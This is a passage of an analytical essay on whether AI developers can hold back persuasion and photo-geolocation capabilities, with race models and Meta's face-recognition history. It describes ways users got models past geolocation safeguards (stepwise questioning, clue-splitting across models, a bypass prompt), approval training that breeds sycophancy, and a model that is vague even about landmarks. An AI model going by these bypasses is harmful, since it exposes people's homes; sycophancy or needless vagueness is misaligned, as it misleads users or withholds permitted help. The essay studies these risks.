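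The instructions mattered about as much. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values.

The researchers then trained for persuasion in two ways. They fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Separately, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and used the one the reward model scored highest.

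| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute, same chat training | +1.83 | higher |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
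| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 | – |
| Personalization | +0.43 | – |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 to 9 points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, most of which already moved people by 9 to 12 points, gained only 0.63 points on average. On these figures, a leading company that declined to use such a reward model would have lost very little persuasive effect.

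That estimate is probably too low. The reward model could only select among replies that the same chatbot had written to the same instructions, and replies from commercial models may have been too similar for selection to make much difference. Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound. A company could also use the predicted change of mind as a reward in reinforcement learning, which would alter the chatbot's weights and might increase its persuasiveness more than selecting replies does.

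The last row of the table is the most troubling for a developer that hopes to avoid making its models more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and, as far as the researchers could tell, differed only in OpenAI's post-training. That training changed persuasiveness more than five times as much as the researchers' reward model did on commercial models. OpenAI has not explained the gain and may not have intended it. If it didn't, a promise not to train for persuasion would not have prevented the largest increase in the study.

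### More claims, less truth

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in the conversations and found that each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves.

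An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims as more true than false. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalization. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. That is 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

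The falsehoods seem to be a by-product rather than what convinces people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Imitating successful conversations made the open models more accurate without clearly changing their persuasiveness. A developer might therefore be able to reduce false claims even if it can't make the model less persuasive. This would address part of the manipulation problem, but a model can also mislead with true statements by leaving out other relevant facts.

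The study also casts doubt on OpenAI's focus on targeting. Personalization, which gave the model information such as the person's initial opinion, age and political party, never added more than 1 point. OpenAI's rule therefore forbids one of the weakest methods in these experiments and allows general, fact-filled argument, which worked best. The rule still has a purpose, because letters that exploit a neighbor's insecurities, which the experiments did not test, are objectionable even if they rarely work.

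All of this happened in paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that few people may choose to have a long, demanding political conversation with a chatbot in ordinary life.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

By 2026 commercial models were more persuasive than expert humans, at least in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four new experiments with 18,978 conversations, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They told the models to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in 2025.

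AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points. It beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6 points, and 56 elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

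The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had this coaching. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came from replying faster and writing more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI began replying in under a second and averaged 294 words. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

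A company could impose a similar limit on political conversations without changing how it trains the model. The limit would be unpopular, because people use chatbots largely to get full answers quickly. Even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and a campaign could run thousands of such conversations at once, which no team of debaters can do.

These results suggest that persuasion is like hacking, where much of the skill came from general improvement. Knowing many facts, finding the relevant ones and writing them up quickly are among the main things people want from a language model. In the 2026 experiments, an instruction was enough to make models use those abilities to persuade.

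### How approval can reward persuasion

Training can also make models more persuasive without anyone measuring it. Developers commonly train models on human approval. People compare answers or press a thumbs-up button, a reward model learns to predict which answers they will like, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot produce more of them. This rewards accuracy when people can tell which answer is right, but when they can't, it also rewards answers that merely sound right.

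Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and users approve of 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. If the model learns to argue more convincingly, so that users approve of 70% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 86% although the model is no more accurate. To reach 86% through accuracy alone, it would have to answer 92% of questions correctly, eliminating more than half of its errors. Training on user approval will favor whichever change is easier to learn.

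The developer in this example never tested the model's persuasiveness but still optimized for it, because the approval score partly measures how well the model convinces people.

Approval data can change a model in ways its developer did not want. *SpecEval* recounts that OpenAI found thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT had made a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy is nearly the opposite of the persuasion in these experiments, since a model that agrees with everyone changes few minds. The incident therefore shows that optimizing for approval is risky, but not that it makes models better at changing opinions. Nothing published links the incident to GPT-4o's 3.5-point gain.

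The October 2026 Model Spec addresses part of this problem. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate. It wants the model to consider how a user might respond if given relevant information or more time to think. Developers could base a training signal on the same principle, for example by asking people to judge an answer again after seeing a fact-check.

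Developers can also optimize persuasion indirectly by rewarding detailed, well-supported answers, the kind that persuaded people most in both sets of experiments. To avoid this, they would have to stop rewarding thoroughness, which would also make their models worse at teaching and research.

### Could Opus 5 run an influence campaign?

Anthropic's promise about Claude Opus 5 covered cyber training but not persuasion. The company did test whether the model could run a political influence campaign on social media. It used the helpful-only version, so the scores reflect ability rather than willingness.

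The model had to run a campaign for several weeks on simulated social networks. It needed phone numbers and email addresses to open accounts, and the networks banned accounts and limited how often each could post. The person in charge could change the campaign's objective partway through. In one scenario the model tried to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it tried to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic reports the median score, out of 32 points, for eight attempts at the hardest level.

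| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign, but the scores don't clearly support that conclusion. The model earned 26 of 32 points in the polarization scenario, and Anthropic does not state what score would count as dangerous. With only eight attempts per model, the small differences between Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance.

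The test measures how well a model carries out a campaign. The networks are simulated and no real person reads the posts, so the score doesn't measure whether the posts would change anyone's mind. A model could be excellent at opening accounts and avoiding bans while writing propaganda that nobody believes. The persuasion experiments supply the model with a willing listener, so they don't measure how well it could carry out a campaign.

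The versions with full safety training refused to take part in either scenario. In a separate test, the released Opus 5 declined all 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's rules. When simulated users raised their demands gradually over a conversation, it responded appropriately 91% of the time.

Anthropic also tries to make its models equally willing to argue for either side of a political issue. It compares their responses to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly on requests to argue for a position, such as persuasive essays, because it more often gave both sides the same commitment and caveats. It also refused fewer of these requests. Treating both sides equally protects against a model that favors one party, but it doesn't limit how persuasive the model can be for either side.

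## Can precise photo geolocation be held back?

Photo geolocation means working out from what a photo shows where it was taken. Skill at this is much easier to measure than skill at persuasion, because the error is the distance between the guess and the true location. Any photo with stored coordinates can be used to score a model's guesses automatically during training. In 2023 a Stanford team trained a system to be as accurate as possible and then did not release it to the public. General-purpose models have since become good at the same task, and their developers have responded with refusals and blocks.

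### From a street scene to coordinates

In the game GeoGuessr, players guess where Google Street View images were taken. Casapu, a world champion at the game, described a top-down method to Georgia Tech. Roads and electricity poles often look the same throughout a country, so the player checks them first, then uses vegetation, landscape and architecture to narrow down the region.

The Stanford system, PIGEON, also goes from coarse to fine, but it uses numbers instead of named clues. Haas, Skreta and colleagues, in *PIGEON*, divided the world into cells that mostly follow administrative borders. A network converts the photo into an embedding and estimates how likely each cell is. In training, the correct cell has a target value of 1, and every other cell has the value

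exp(−(*d* − *d*₀) / 75)

where *d* is the distance in kilometers from the photo's true location to the center of that cell, and *d*₀ is the distance to the center of the correct cell. A cell whose center is 75 km farther away gets 0.37, and one 750 km farther away gets almost nothing, so the model learns that a near miss is better than a wild guess. In a last step, called refinement, PIGEON compares the photo with training photos from the five likeliest cells and answers with the coordinates of the best match.

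Chatbots can describe the clues they use to locate a photo. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) categorized the clues that three leading models used to locate photos of homes. The most common clues included architecture, vegetation, lighting, license plates, street signs and trash bins.

### Why the last kilometers matter most

Researchers usually report the share of guesses that fall within 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km of the true location. These distances correspond roughly to a street, a city, a region, a country and a continent.

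A circle with a radius of 25 km covers 1,963 square kilometers, 625 times as much as a circle with a radius of 1 km. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 homes per square kilometer, the larger circle contains almost two million homes and the smaller one about 3,100. A stalker who knows what the front door looks like could check 3,100 homes using street-level images. California's privacy law uses an even smaller radius, treating a location as "precise" if it places someone within 1,850 feet (564 meters), a circle of about one square kilometer.

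What a photo's location reveals about someone also depends on the kind of photo. *Not Where You Think* (2026), which tests models on 525 ordinary outdoor photos, distinguishes between nature, city, and residential scenes. According to the paper, nature scenes may reveal a place someone visited, city scenes their routines, and residential scenes where they live.

Some popular scores barely change over the last few kilometers. In GeoGuessr, an answer 5 km away earns nearly as many points as one 500 meters away. Postma and Ramalho (2026) therefore added a logarithmic score in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, so that an improvement from 5 km to 500 meters counts as much as one from 500 km to 50 km. They work for Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public photos and videos, and often need to find the exact spot.

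### PIGEON was optimized, then withheld

Haas and colleagues trained PIGEON on 400,000 Street View images from 100,000 locations. It beat a leading GeoGuessr professional in all six games. The researchers also removed its components one after another and tested each simpler version on 5,000 new locations.

| Version of PIGEON | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | GeoGuessr score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
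| Final model | 5.4% | 40.4% | 78.3% | 94.5% | 4,525 |
| Slightly simpler, with refinement | 4.8% | 39.9% | 79.0% | 94.8% | 4,531 |
| The same without refinement | 1.3% | 35.0% | 78.5% | 94.8% | 4,522 |
| Much simpler, four photos per place | 1.1% | 32.5% | 75.3% | 92.9% | 4,442 |
| The same with one photo per place | 0.9% | 24.2% | 59.0% | 82.8% | 3,986 |

Without refinement, PIGEON would have lost nearly three-quarters of its street-level accuracy and about five percentage points of its city-level accuracy, but almost none at larger distances. Its GeoGuessr score would have fallen by only 9 points. The team could therefore have left street-level accuracy, the most dangerous kind, unoptimized and still had an excellent GeoGuessr player. Instead, it added refinement specifically to improve street-level and city-level accuracy.

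The researchers exercised restraint at release, publishing the code but withholding the model's weights and training data "for privacy and safety reasons", according to the project's web page, *PIGEON* (2024). They offer access case by case for uses they consider socially beneficial, and have worked with INTERPOL on a criminal investigation. In the paper, they noted that no system could yet reliably locate photos to street level, and warned that the risks would grow with precision.

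Like Kyutai's missing voice encoder, this was an access restriction. It let INTERPOL benefit from the full model, but anyone who collected similar images could use the public code to train a replacement. It also didn't affect models other developers were building.

### General models learned it too

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which can reason about images, and ChatGPT users soon found that the models were very good at working out where photos were taken. OpenAI presented this as one use of "visual reasoning" and mentioned benefits for accessibility, research and emergency response, according to PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025). A spokesperson told PCMag reporter Forlini that OpenAI had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and was monitoring for abuse. In that statement, OpenAI did not say whether it had also trained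 the models to locate photos.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that part of the skill comes from general reasoning. They told four models that don't normally reason at length to work through the visual clues before answering. On photos for which the models had already given an address, this raised the share of guesses within California's 1,850-foot limit by an average of 4.9 percentage points. The models' parameters had not changed, so the gain came from using existing knowledge better. The same kind of spillover made Claude Opus 5 better at finding software flaws. The experiment doesn't rule out that some developers also train for geolocation, since better instructions can also bring out a trained skill.

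OpenAI's refusals did not stop o3 from locating private homes. Luo and colleagues took 500 photos in California, many showing houses or staged selfies, and asked "Where is it?" With one guess per photo, o3 gave a usable address 81% of the time. Across the whole set, 14.7% of its guesses fell within the legal limit, compared with 6.0% for 268 people without special training. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 gave an address for only about a quarter of the photos.

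A model that rarely gives a location may still be able to find one. GPT-4o gave a usable address for 13% of the photos, but when the researchers told it to reason about the clues, it gave one for 74% of the photos it had not answered before. Only 11.6% of those photos got an address within the legal limit, so some of the earlier non-answers may have reflected difficulty as well as caution. The usual metric counts a refusal as a miss, so it does not separate the two. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), GPT-5 answered 87% of requests on a selection of these photos and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 70%. GPT-5 placed more of the photos within 25 km (57% against 50%), but Claude placed a higher share of the photos it answered within that distance (71% against 65%).

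By autumn 2026 the best general models were strong at this task. Postma and Ramalho gave each model 52 photos that had never been online and asked for one set of coordinates per photo. The top models, from Anthropic and Google, placed more than half within 25 km, and several models placed at least 10 within 1 km. With so few photos, a result of 10 out of 52 is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 32%. PIGEON's 5% is only roughly comparable because it came from different images, though PIGEON had the advantage of four views of each place.

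Refusals were rare in that test. Mistral's model declined once, for lack of information, and GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, called four photos unsuitable.

Anthropic now treats the skill as a misuse risk. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of whether the company's models can find people from fragmentary information. It concludes that models have become useful to people who want to misuse Anthropic's platform for surveillance, and that safeguards such as a new classifier are necessary.

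### When a newer model does worse

In August 2025 it looked as if OpenAI's models might have become worse at geolocation. Bellingcat compared 24 models on 20 of its staff's holiday photos and scored each answer from 0 to 10. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which republished the results, Google's AI Mode came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the OpenAI model that had won two months earlier. In a photo of a street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high had identified the street, while GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. GPT-5 also placed a Dutch beach in France.

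Bellingcat suggested that OpenAI had sacrificed accuracy for speed. The lower score could also come from deliberate restraint, a change in how ChatGPT processes images, or chance, since the test used only 20 photos. An outsider who sees only the answers cannot tell which of these happened.

GPT-5's errors suggest a general loss of quality more than a privacy measure, because the model got whole countries wrong. A developer that wanted to protect people's addresses would presumably make the model less accurate at 1 km and leave it accurate at 750 km.

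Other tests found no decline. In Luo and colleagues' California photos, GPT-5 placed 17.4% within the legal limit, ahead of o3 (14.7%) and o4-mini (12.1%). *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in which GPT-5 placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km, compared with 25.0% for o3 and 22.8% for o4-mini. Bellingcat used GPT-5 through a ChatGPT subscription, while Luo and colleagues set its reasoning effort themselves, so the model may have reasoned for different lengths of time in the two tests. If OpenAI had announced in August 2025 that it was holding back geolocation, Bellingcat's result would have seemed to confirm it, and the other two would have contradicted it.

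### Answering only with the city

A developer that cannot keep a model from learning precise geolocation could still have it name only the city. This would be a partial form of refusal training.

The rule would protect a home address when the attacker has only the photo. It would do little for someone hiding from a violent former partner, who needs to keep even the city secret. It would also work badly in the countryside, where naming a village may narrow the search to a few dozen houses. A rule based on population, such as never narrowing a location to an area with fewer than 100,000 people, would protect rural residents better than a fixed distance.

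A city name is also enough for some kinds of fraud. Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position* (2026) describes a test in which two models named the city and country of more than 90% of travel photos. A scammer could then send the victim a fake bank alert about a suspicious purchase in the city they are visiting, an example that IT之家's *准确率87%-91%，AI可通过图片视觉线索识别拍照地点* (2026) takes from the security company McAfee.

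Journalists would keep part of the benefit if models named only the city. Bellingcat found that the best models are very good at identifying the right area but far from perfect at finding the exact spot, so people still have to finish and check the work. Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins, quoted by Willison (2025), compared the models to an electric whisk, which gets "the same job done quicker." But an investigator given only a city name would lose the suggested street, which could be checked against satellite images in minutes. Rescuers would lose more, because a team looking for an injured hiker can search one square kilometer but not two thousand. OpenAI named emergency response as a reason to offer the skill. Vetted access to exact answers, as with PIGEON and INTERPOL, would help organizations that can apply in advance, but not the hiker's family.

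### Matching the answer to the photo

A more flexible design lets the model decide how precise to be. Few people would object if it named the casino in a tourist's photo of Las Vegas, but revealing the exact location of a protest could endanger the people in the picture.

Yang and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction. People reviewed 1,200 photos, most of them chosen because they contained something sensitive, and decided whether a model should give the exact location, give only the city or country, or decline. The researchers then asked the models where the photos were taken, first with one direct question and then step by step, starting with the country, then the city, and so on.

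| Model | Too precise, one question | Too vague, one question | Too precise, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 57.5% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 18.1% |

When asked a single question, the best model chose the right level of detail only 49.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 protected privacy best, mostly by giving vague answers about everything, including landmarks.

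A fixed city-level rule would also make the model less useful on many of these photos. When the researchers used a prompt designed to get around the safeguards, GPT-5 gave almost every location exactly, which was too precise for 61% of the photos. An exact answer was therefore acceptable for roughly 39%.

Part of the problem is that models don't act on what they can recognize. GPT-5 picked the right level of disclosure for 65% of photos when it had written guidelines and three options to choose from, but for only 45% when it answered freely. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap inside four small open models. A simple statistical readout of a model's internal activity, taken before it began to answer, predicted the right level for 54 to 59% of photos, while the models' answers were right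 for 28 to 47%.

The team used this signal to correct the answers. Their method reads the suitable level of detail from the model's internal activity, then adds a fixed set of numbers to that activity as the model writes to push the answer toward less or more detail. For a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, this raised accuracy from 39% to 54%. A written privacy policy in the instructions did worse than no policy. It cut the share of overly precise answers from 41% to 24%, but raised that of overly vague ones from 21% to 41%.

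### Narrowing a coarse answer

Even a model that always starts with the city can reveal the address if it answers follow-up questions. Suppose someone asks whether the photo was taken north or south of the river, then east or west of the station, and each reply halves the remaining area. Narrowing a 25 km circle to a 1 km circle reduces the area by a factor of 625, which takes ten such questions (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The limit therefore has to apply to everything the model reveals in a conversation, and ideally across several conversations about the same photo.

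Current models are weak at withholding precise locations. Yang and colleagues looked separately at photos that people had not taken to show a location. When asked directly, o3 gave the exact location of 35% of them, and when asked step by step in a series of ordinary, polite questions, 97%. A prompt designed to get around its safeguards was much less effective, getting the exact location of only 17%.

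Geolocation also becomes more accurate with several photos of the same place. In the simpler version of PIGEON, using four views instead of one cut the median error from 131 to 61 km. Extra photos can also defeat some ways of making answers deliberately less precise. If the model moves each answer by a random distance, with a standard deviation of 10 km in each direction, averaging the answers for 25 photos of the same house reduces the added error to about 2 km. Naming only the city avoids this, because every photo of the house gets the same answer. But city names for a series of dated vacation photos would still show when the owner's house is empty.

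A user can also ask for the clues instead of the location. A model that won't name the street may still read out a shop sign or describe an unusual roof, and the user can give those details to another system. Luo and colleagues tested this by having one model list the clues and another guess the address. For photos the models were already willing to locate, this raised the share within the legal limit by an average of 6.4 points over step-by-step reasoning by a single model. The second system could be a specialized tool such as Raven. Antipov (2026) reports in *Спрятаться не выйдет даже в туалете* that Raven looks for exact addresses from the interior of a room, without GPS data or a view from the window.

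## Does restraint survive competition?

The Stanford team kept PIGEON private, but general-purpose models soon offered much the same skill to anyone. Any company that holds back a capability gives up sales, and a rival may supply the capability anyway. Whether the company sticks to its decision depends on how much business it would lose and on how much going ahead would expose it to lawsuits and lost trust. Face recognition has the longest record of such decisions, and there law and publicity seem to have mattered more than what rivals did.

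### A game between two companies

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B each earn $100 million a year from similar AI assistants. Either could add a feature that customers want and criminals could misuse, at a cost of $10 million a year. If only one adds it, that company gains $30 million in sales, and the other loses $40 million because customers leave and it cuts prices. If both add it, neither wins customers from the other, and both pay the $10 million. The table gives the yearly profits in millions, with A's first.

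| | B holds back | B adds the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 100, 100 | 60, 120 |
| **A adds the feature** | 120, 60 | 90, 90 |

A earns more by adding the feature, whatever B does: 120 instead of 100 if B holds back, and 90 instead of 60 if B adds it too. B faces the same choice, so both add the feature and each earns 90, although each would have earned 100 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

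Now suppose that any company with the feature also expects to lose an amount *L* a year to lawsuits, fines and damage to its reputation.

| *L*, in millions | If B holds back, A | If B adds the feature, A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | adds it | adds it | Both add it |
| Between 20 and 30 | holds back | adds it | Restraint lasts until one company defects |
| Above 30 | holds back | holds back | Restraint is stable |

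When *L* is 25 and B holds back, A earns 100 by holding back too and 95 by adding the feature. If B adds the feature, A earns 65 by adding it too and 60 by holding back. A single defection therefore ends the restraint, and the suspicion that B will defect can be enough. If A thinks B will add the feature with probability *p*, it expects to earn 100 − 40*p* by holding back and 95 − 30*p* by adding the feature, so it adds the feature once *p* exceeds 50%. When *L* is 21, the threshold is 10%.

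Restraint can also be stable without any liability if few customers want the feature. If the changes in sales were a fifth as large, a company adding the feature alone would spend $10 million to gain $6 million in sales. Holding back would then be more profitable, so it would be little evidence of how the company would behave if more money were involved.

Liability protects the arrangement only if both companies face it. If B operates where courts can't reach it, B adds the feature, and A follows unless its own *L* is above 30. Having more companies also makes it more likely that at least one will defect. If each has an independent 10% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that all of them hold back is 81% with two companies but only 35% with ten.

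Companies that compete for many years have another reason to hold back. With no liability, A gains 20 in the year it defects but loses 10 in every later year that B copies the feature, so A has lost money overall by the third year of copying. This threat deters A only if B notices quickly. If B needs three years to notice, A gains 60 first and ends up worse off only if B copies the feature for more than six years. Changes to training data are much harder for a rival to observe than a new button in an app.

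### What race models add, and where they fit badly

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is the best-known model of this kind. It describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

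Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead in capability by Δ. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ / *e*

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ / *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, this limit is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would cut this to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that additional teams increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about everyone's capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut precautions.

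Information has the opposite effect in the two-company game, where A holds back only if it believes that B is doing the same. Evidence that B is keeping its promise makes it safer for A to hold back, but restraint becomes harder for A to sustain if it also learns that B is close behind. If B publishes low test scores to prove its restraint, it also shows A how close it is.

Race models have weaknesses when applied to a single capability. They usually have one prize, but AI companies share markets, and a company that does no cyber training can still sell a good programming assistant. In these models caution is always a disadvantage, although some customers prefer a cautious supplier. The payoffs are guesses, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion, as the different values of *L* show.

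Talk of a race can also lead companies not to cooperate on safety, by convincing them that others won't. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development as one of four strategies for cooperation. They believe many companies would prefer to develop AI at a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but that competition leads them to invest less in safety than they otherwise would. This makes responsible development a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from cooperating but each company is tempted not to.

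Of their five factors that favor cooperation, trust lowers A's estimate of *p* in the two-company game, and the other four change the profits in the table. A greater benefit from joint restraint raises the 100, a smaller loss for a company that holds back alone raises the 60, a smaller reward for defecting lowers the 120, and a worse result when everyone defects lowers the 90. Laws, contracts and shared research can change all of these, so competition does not make defection inevitable.

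### Why Facebook gave up face recognition

In 2011 Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built face recognition for phones but had decided not to release it because people could misuse it. The technology was on the market anyway, because Facebook was already scanning users' photos and suggesting the names of people in them.

Meta, Facebook's owner, announced in November 2021 that it would shut down this face-recognition tool and delete more than a billion face templates, the numerical descriptions it used to recognize people. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) puts Meta's settlements at nearly $7 billion. Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion in July 2019 and agreed to pay Illinois consumers $650 million in March 2021 and Texas $1.4 billion in July 2024. In a later post, EFF argued that Meta had stopped only because of the legal and financial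 consequences.

The first two settlements came before the shutdown, which partly supports EFF. But $7 billion overstates what face recognition cost Meta, because the federal case was a broad privacy investigation and face recognition was only one issue in it. Without that case, the total is about $2 billion, most of which Meta agreed to pay after it had closed the tool. The federal settlement also required Facebook to obtain consent before using face recognition, so Meta could have kept a version for people who agreed.

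Meta probably gave up little by not doing so. Suggesting names for photos was a convenience, and Facebook could sell advertising without it. In the two-company game, *L* was high and demand for the feature was probably low, which is when restraint should be most stable. Meta's restraint doesn't seem to have depended on any rival's.

Meta also dropped a plan to put face recognition in its first camera glasses in 2021 because of technical challenges and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). A company gives up less by holding a product back for ethical reasons when the product does not yet work well.

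### NameTag

By early 2026 Meta was working on the idea again. In February The New York Times reported on an internal memo about Name Tag, a feature that would let wearers of Meta's smart glasses identify people and learn about them through its AI assistant. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) says engineers reportedly considered two versions. One would recognize only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms. The other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram, which would include most of the strangers a stalker might want to identify.

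According to the memo, Meta also intended to launch "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups it expected to attack the feature would be busy with other concerns. It planned to introduce the feature at a conference for blind people before offering it to everyone.

More than 70 advocacy groups urged Meta to drop its plan to add facial recognition to its smart glasses, arguing that no design change or opt-out could resolve their concerns (ACLU of Massachusetts, *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature*, 2026). Meta responded in April, "Our competitors offer this type of facial recognition product, we do not," and added that it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before releasing anything (reprinted in Gizmodo, *Meta Thinks Its Smart Glasses Could Stalk People in a 'Thoughtful' Way*).

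Meta was not selling the feature, but it had already installed much of the software on its customers' phones. On June 4, WIRED reported finding dormant face-recognition code in the Meta AI app, which people need to connect the glasses to a phone. The app had more than 50 million downloads and had contained core parts of the system since January, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*.

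The system used three AI models. One detected faces in the camera's pictures, another cropped them, and the third converted each face into a faceprint, a set of numbers that describes it. The app would compare the faceprint with others stored on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. It would also store faces it did not recognize for later processing. Security researchers rebuilt parts of the system and found it nearly functional.

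On June 5, one day after WIRED's report, Meta released an update that removed the code (Engadget, *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). Meta denied that the timing was related to the report (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said that the company could not explain how the feature would work because "the feature does not exist", and that it had made no final decision. Meta did not tell WIRED whether it had already built the database of faces.

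In July, after the code had been removed, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still considering face identification. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the most common request from blind users is to know who is in the room. Veterans with brain injuries had asked for help remembering whom they were talking to. Bosworth said these users wanted to recognize people they knew and didn't need a central database of faces. Recognizing only familiar people would serve them well, but the version that covers every public Instagram account goes far beyond that.

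Social Media Today also cites a WIRED report that Meta had talked with Rank One, a face-recognition company, and reports that Meta denied having concrete plans. As of autumn 2026, Meta had neither launched the feature nor ruled it out. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that in late October, senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey called Meta's camera glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" and asked the company to reply by November 25.

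### Competition, law or publicity?

To separate the causes of these decisions, it helps to look at what had changed shortly before each one.

| Decision | Competition | Law | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing Facebook's tool, November 2021 | No known change | Illinois settlement eight months earlier | Years of criticism |
| Developing NameTag, by January 2026 | Meta wanted to keep its lead in wearables | Looser federal policy on AI, but state privacy laws still applied | Meta expected its critics to be busy |
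| Removing the code, June 2026 | No known change | No known change | WIRED's report one day earlier |

Competition is most plausible as a cause of Meta's decision to develop NameTag. TechCentral.ie's *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses* (2026) attributes the plan to Meta's wish to maintain its lead in wearable technology. But a company protecting its lead differs from a careful company that reluctantly follows a rival that didn't hold back. Meta did say in April that competitors already sold such products, though its statement named none. If that was true, Meta had kept the feature off the market while rivals sold it, although it was preparing to follow them.

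Publicity is the best explanation for the removal, since neither the market nor the law is likely to have changed overnight. Publicity may still have added legal pressure, because a published description of the code gives future plaintiffs something to sue over. No customer was using the code, so Meta lost little by removing it, and the case does not show that bad publicity could make Meta withdraw a popular feature.

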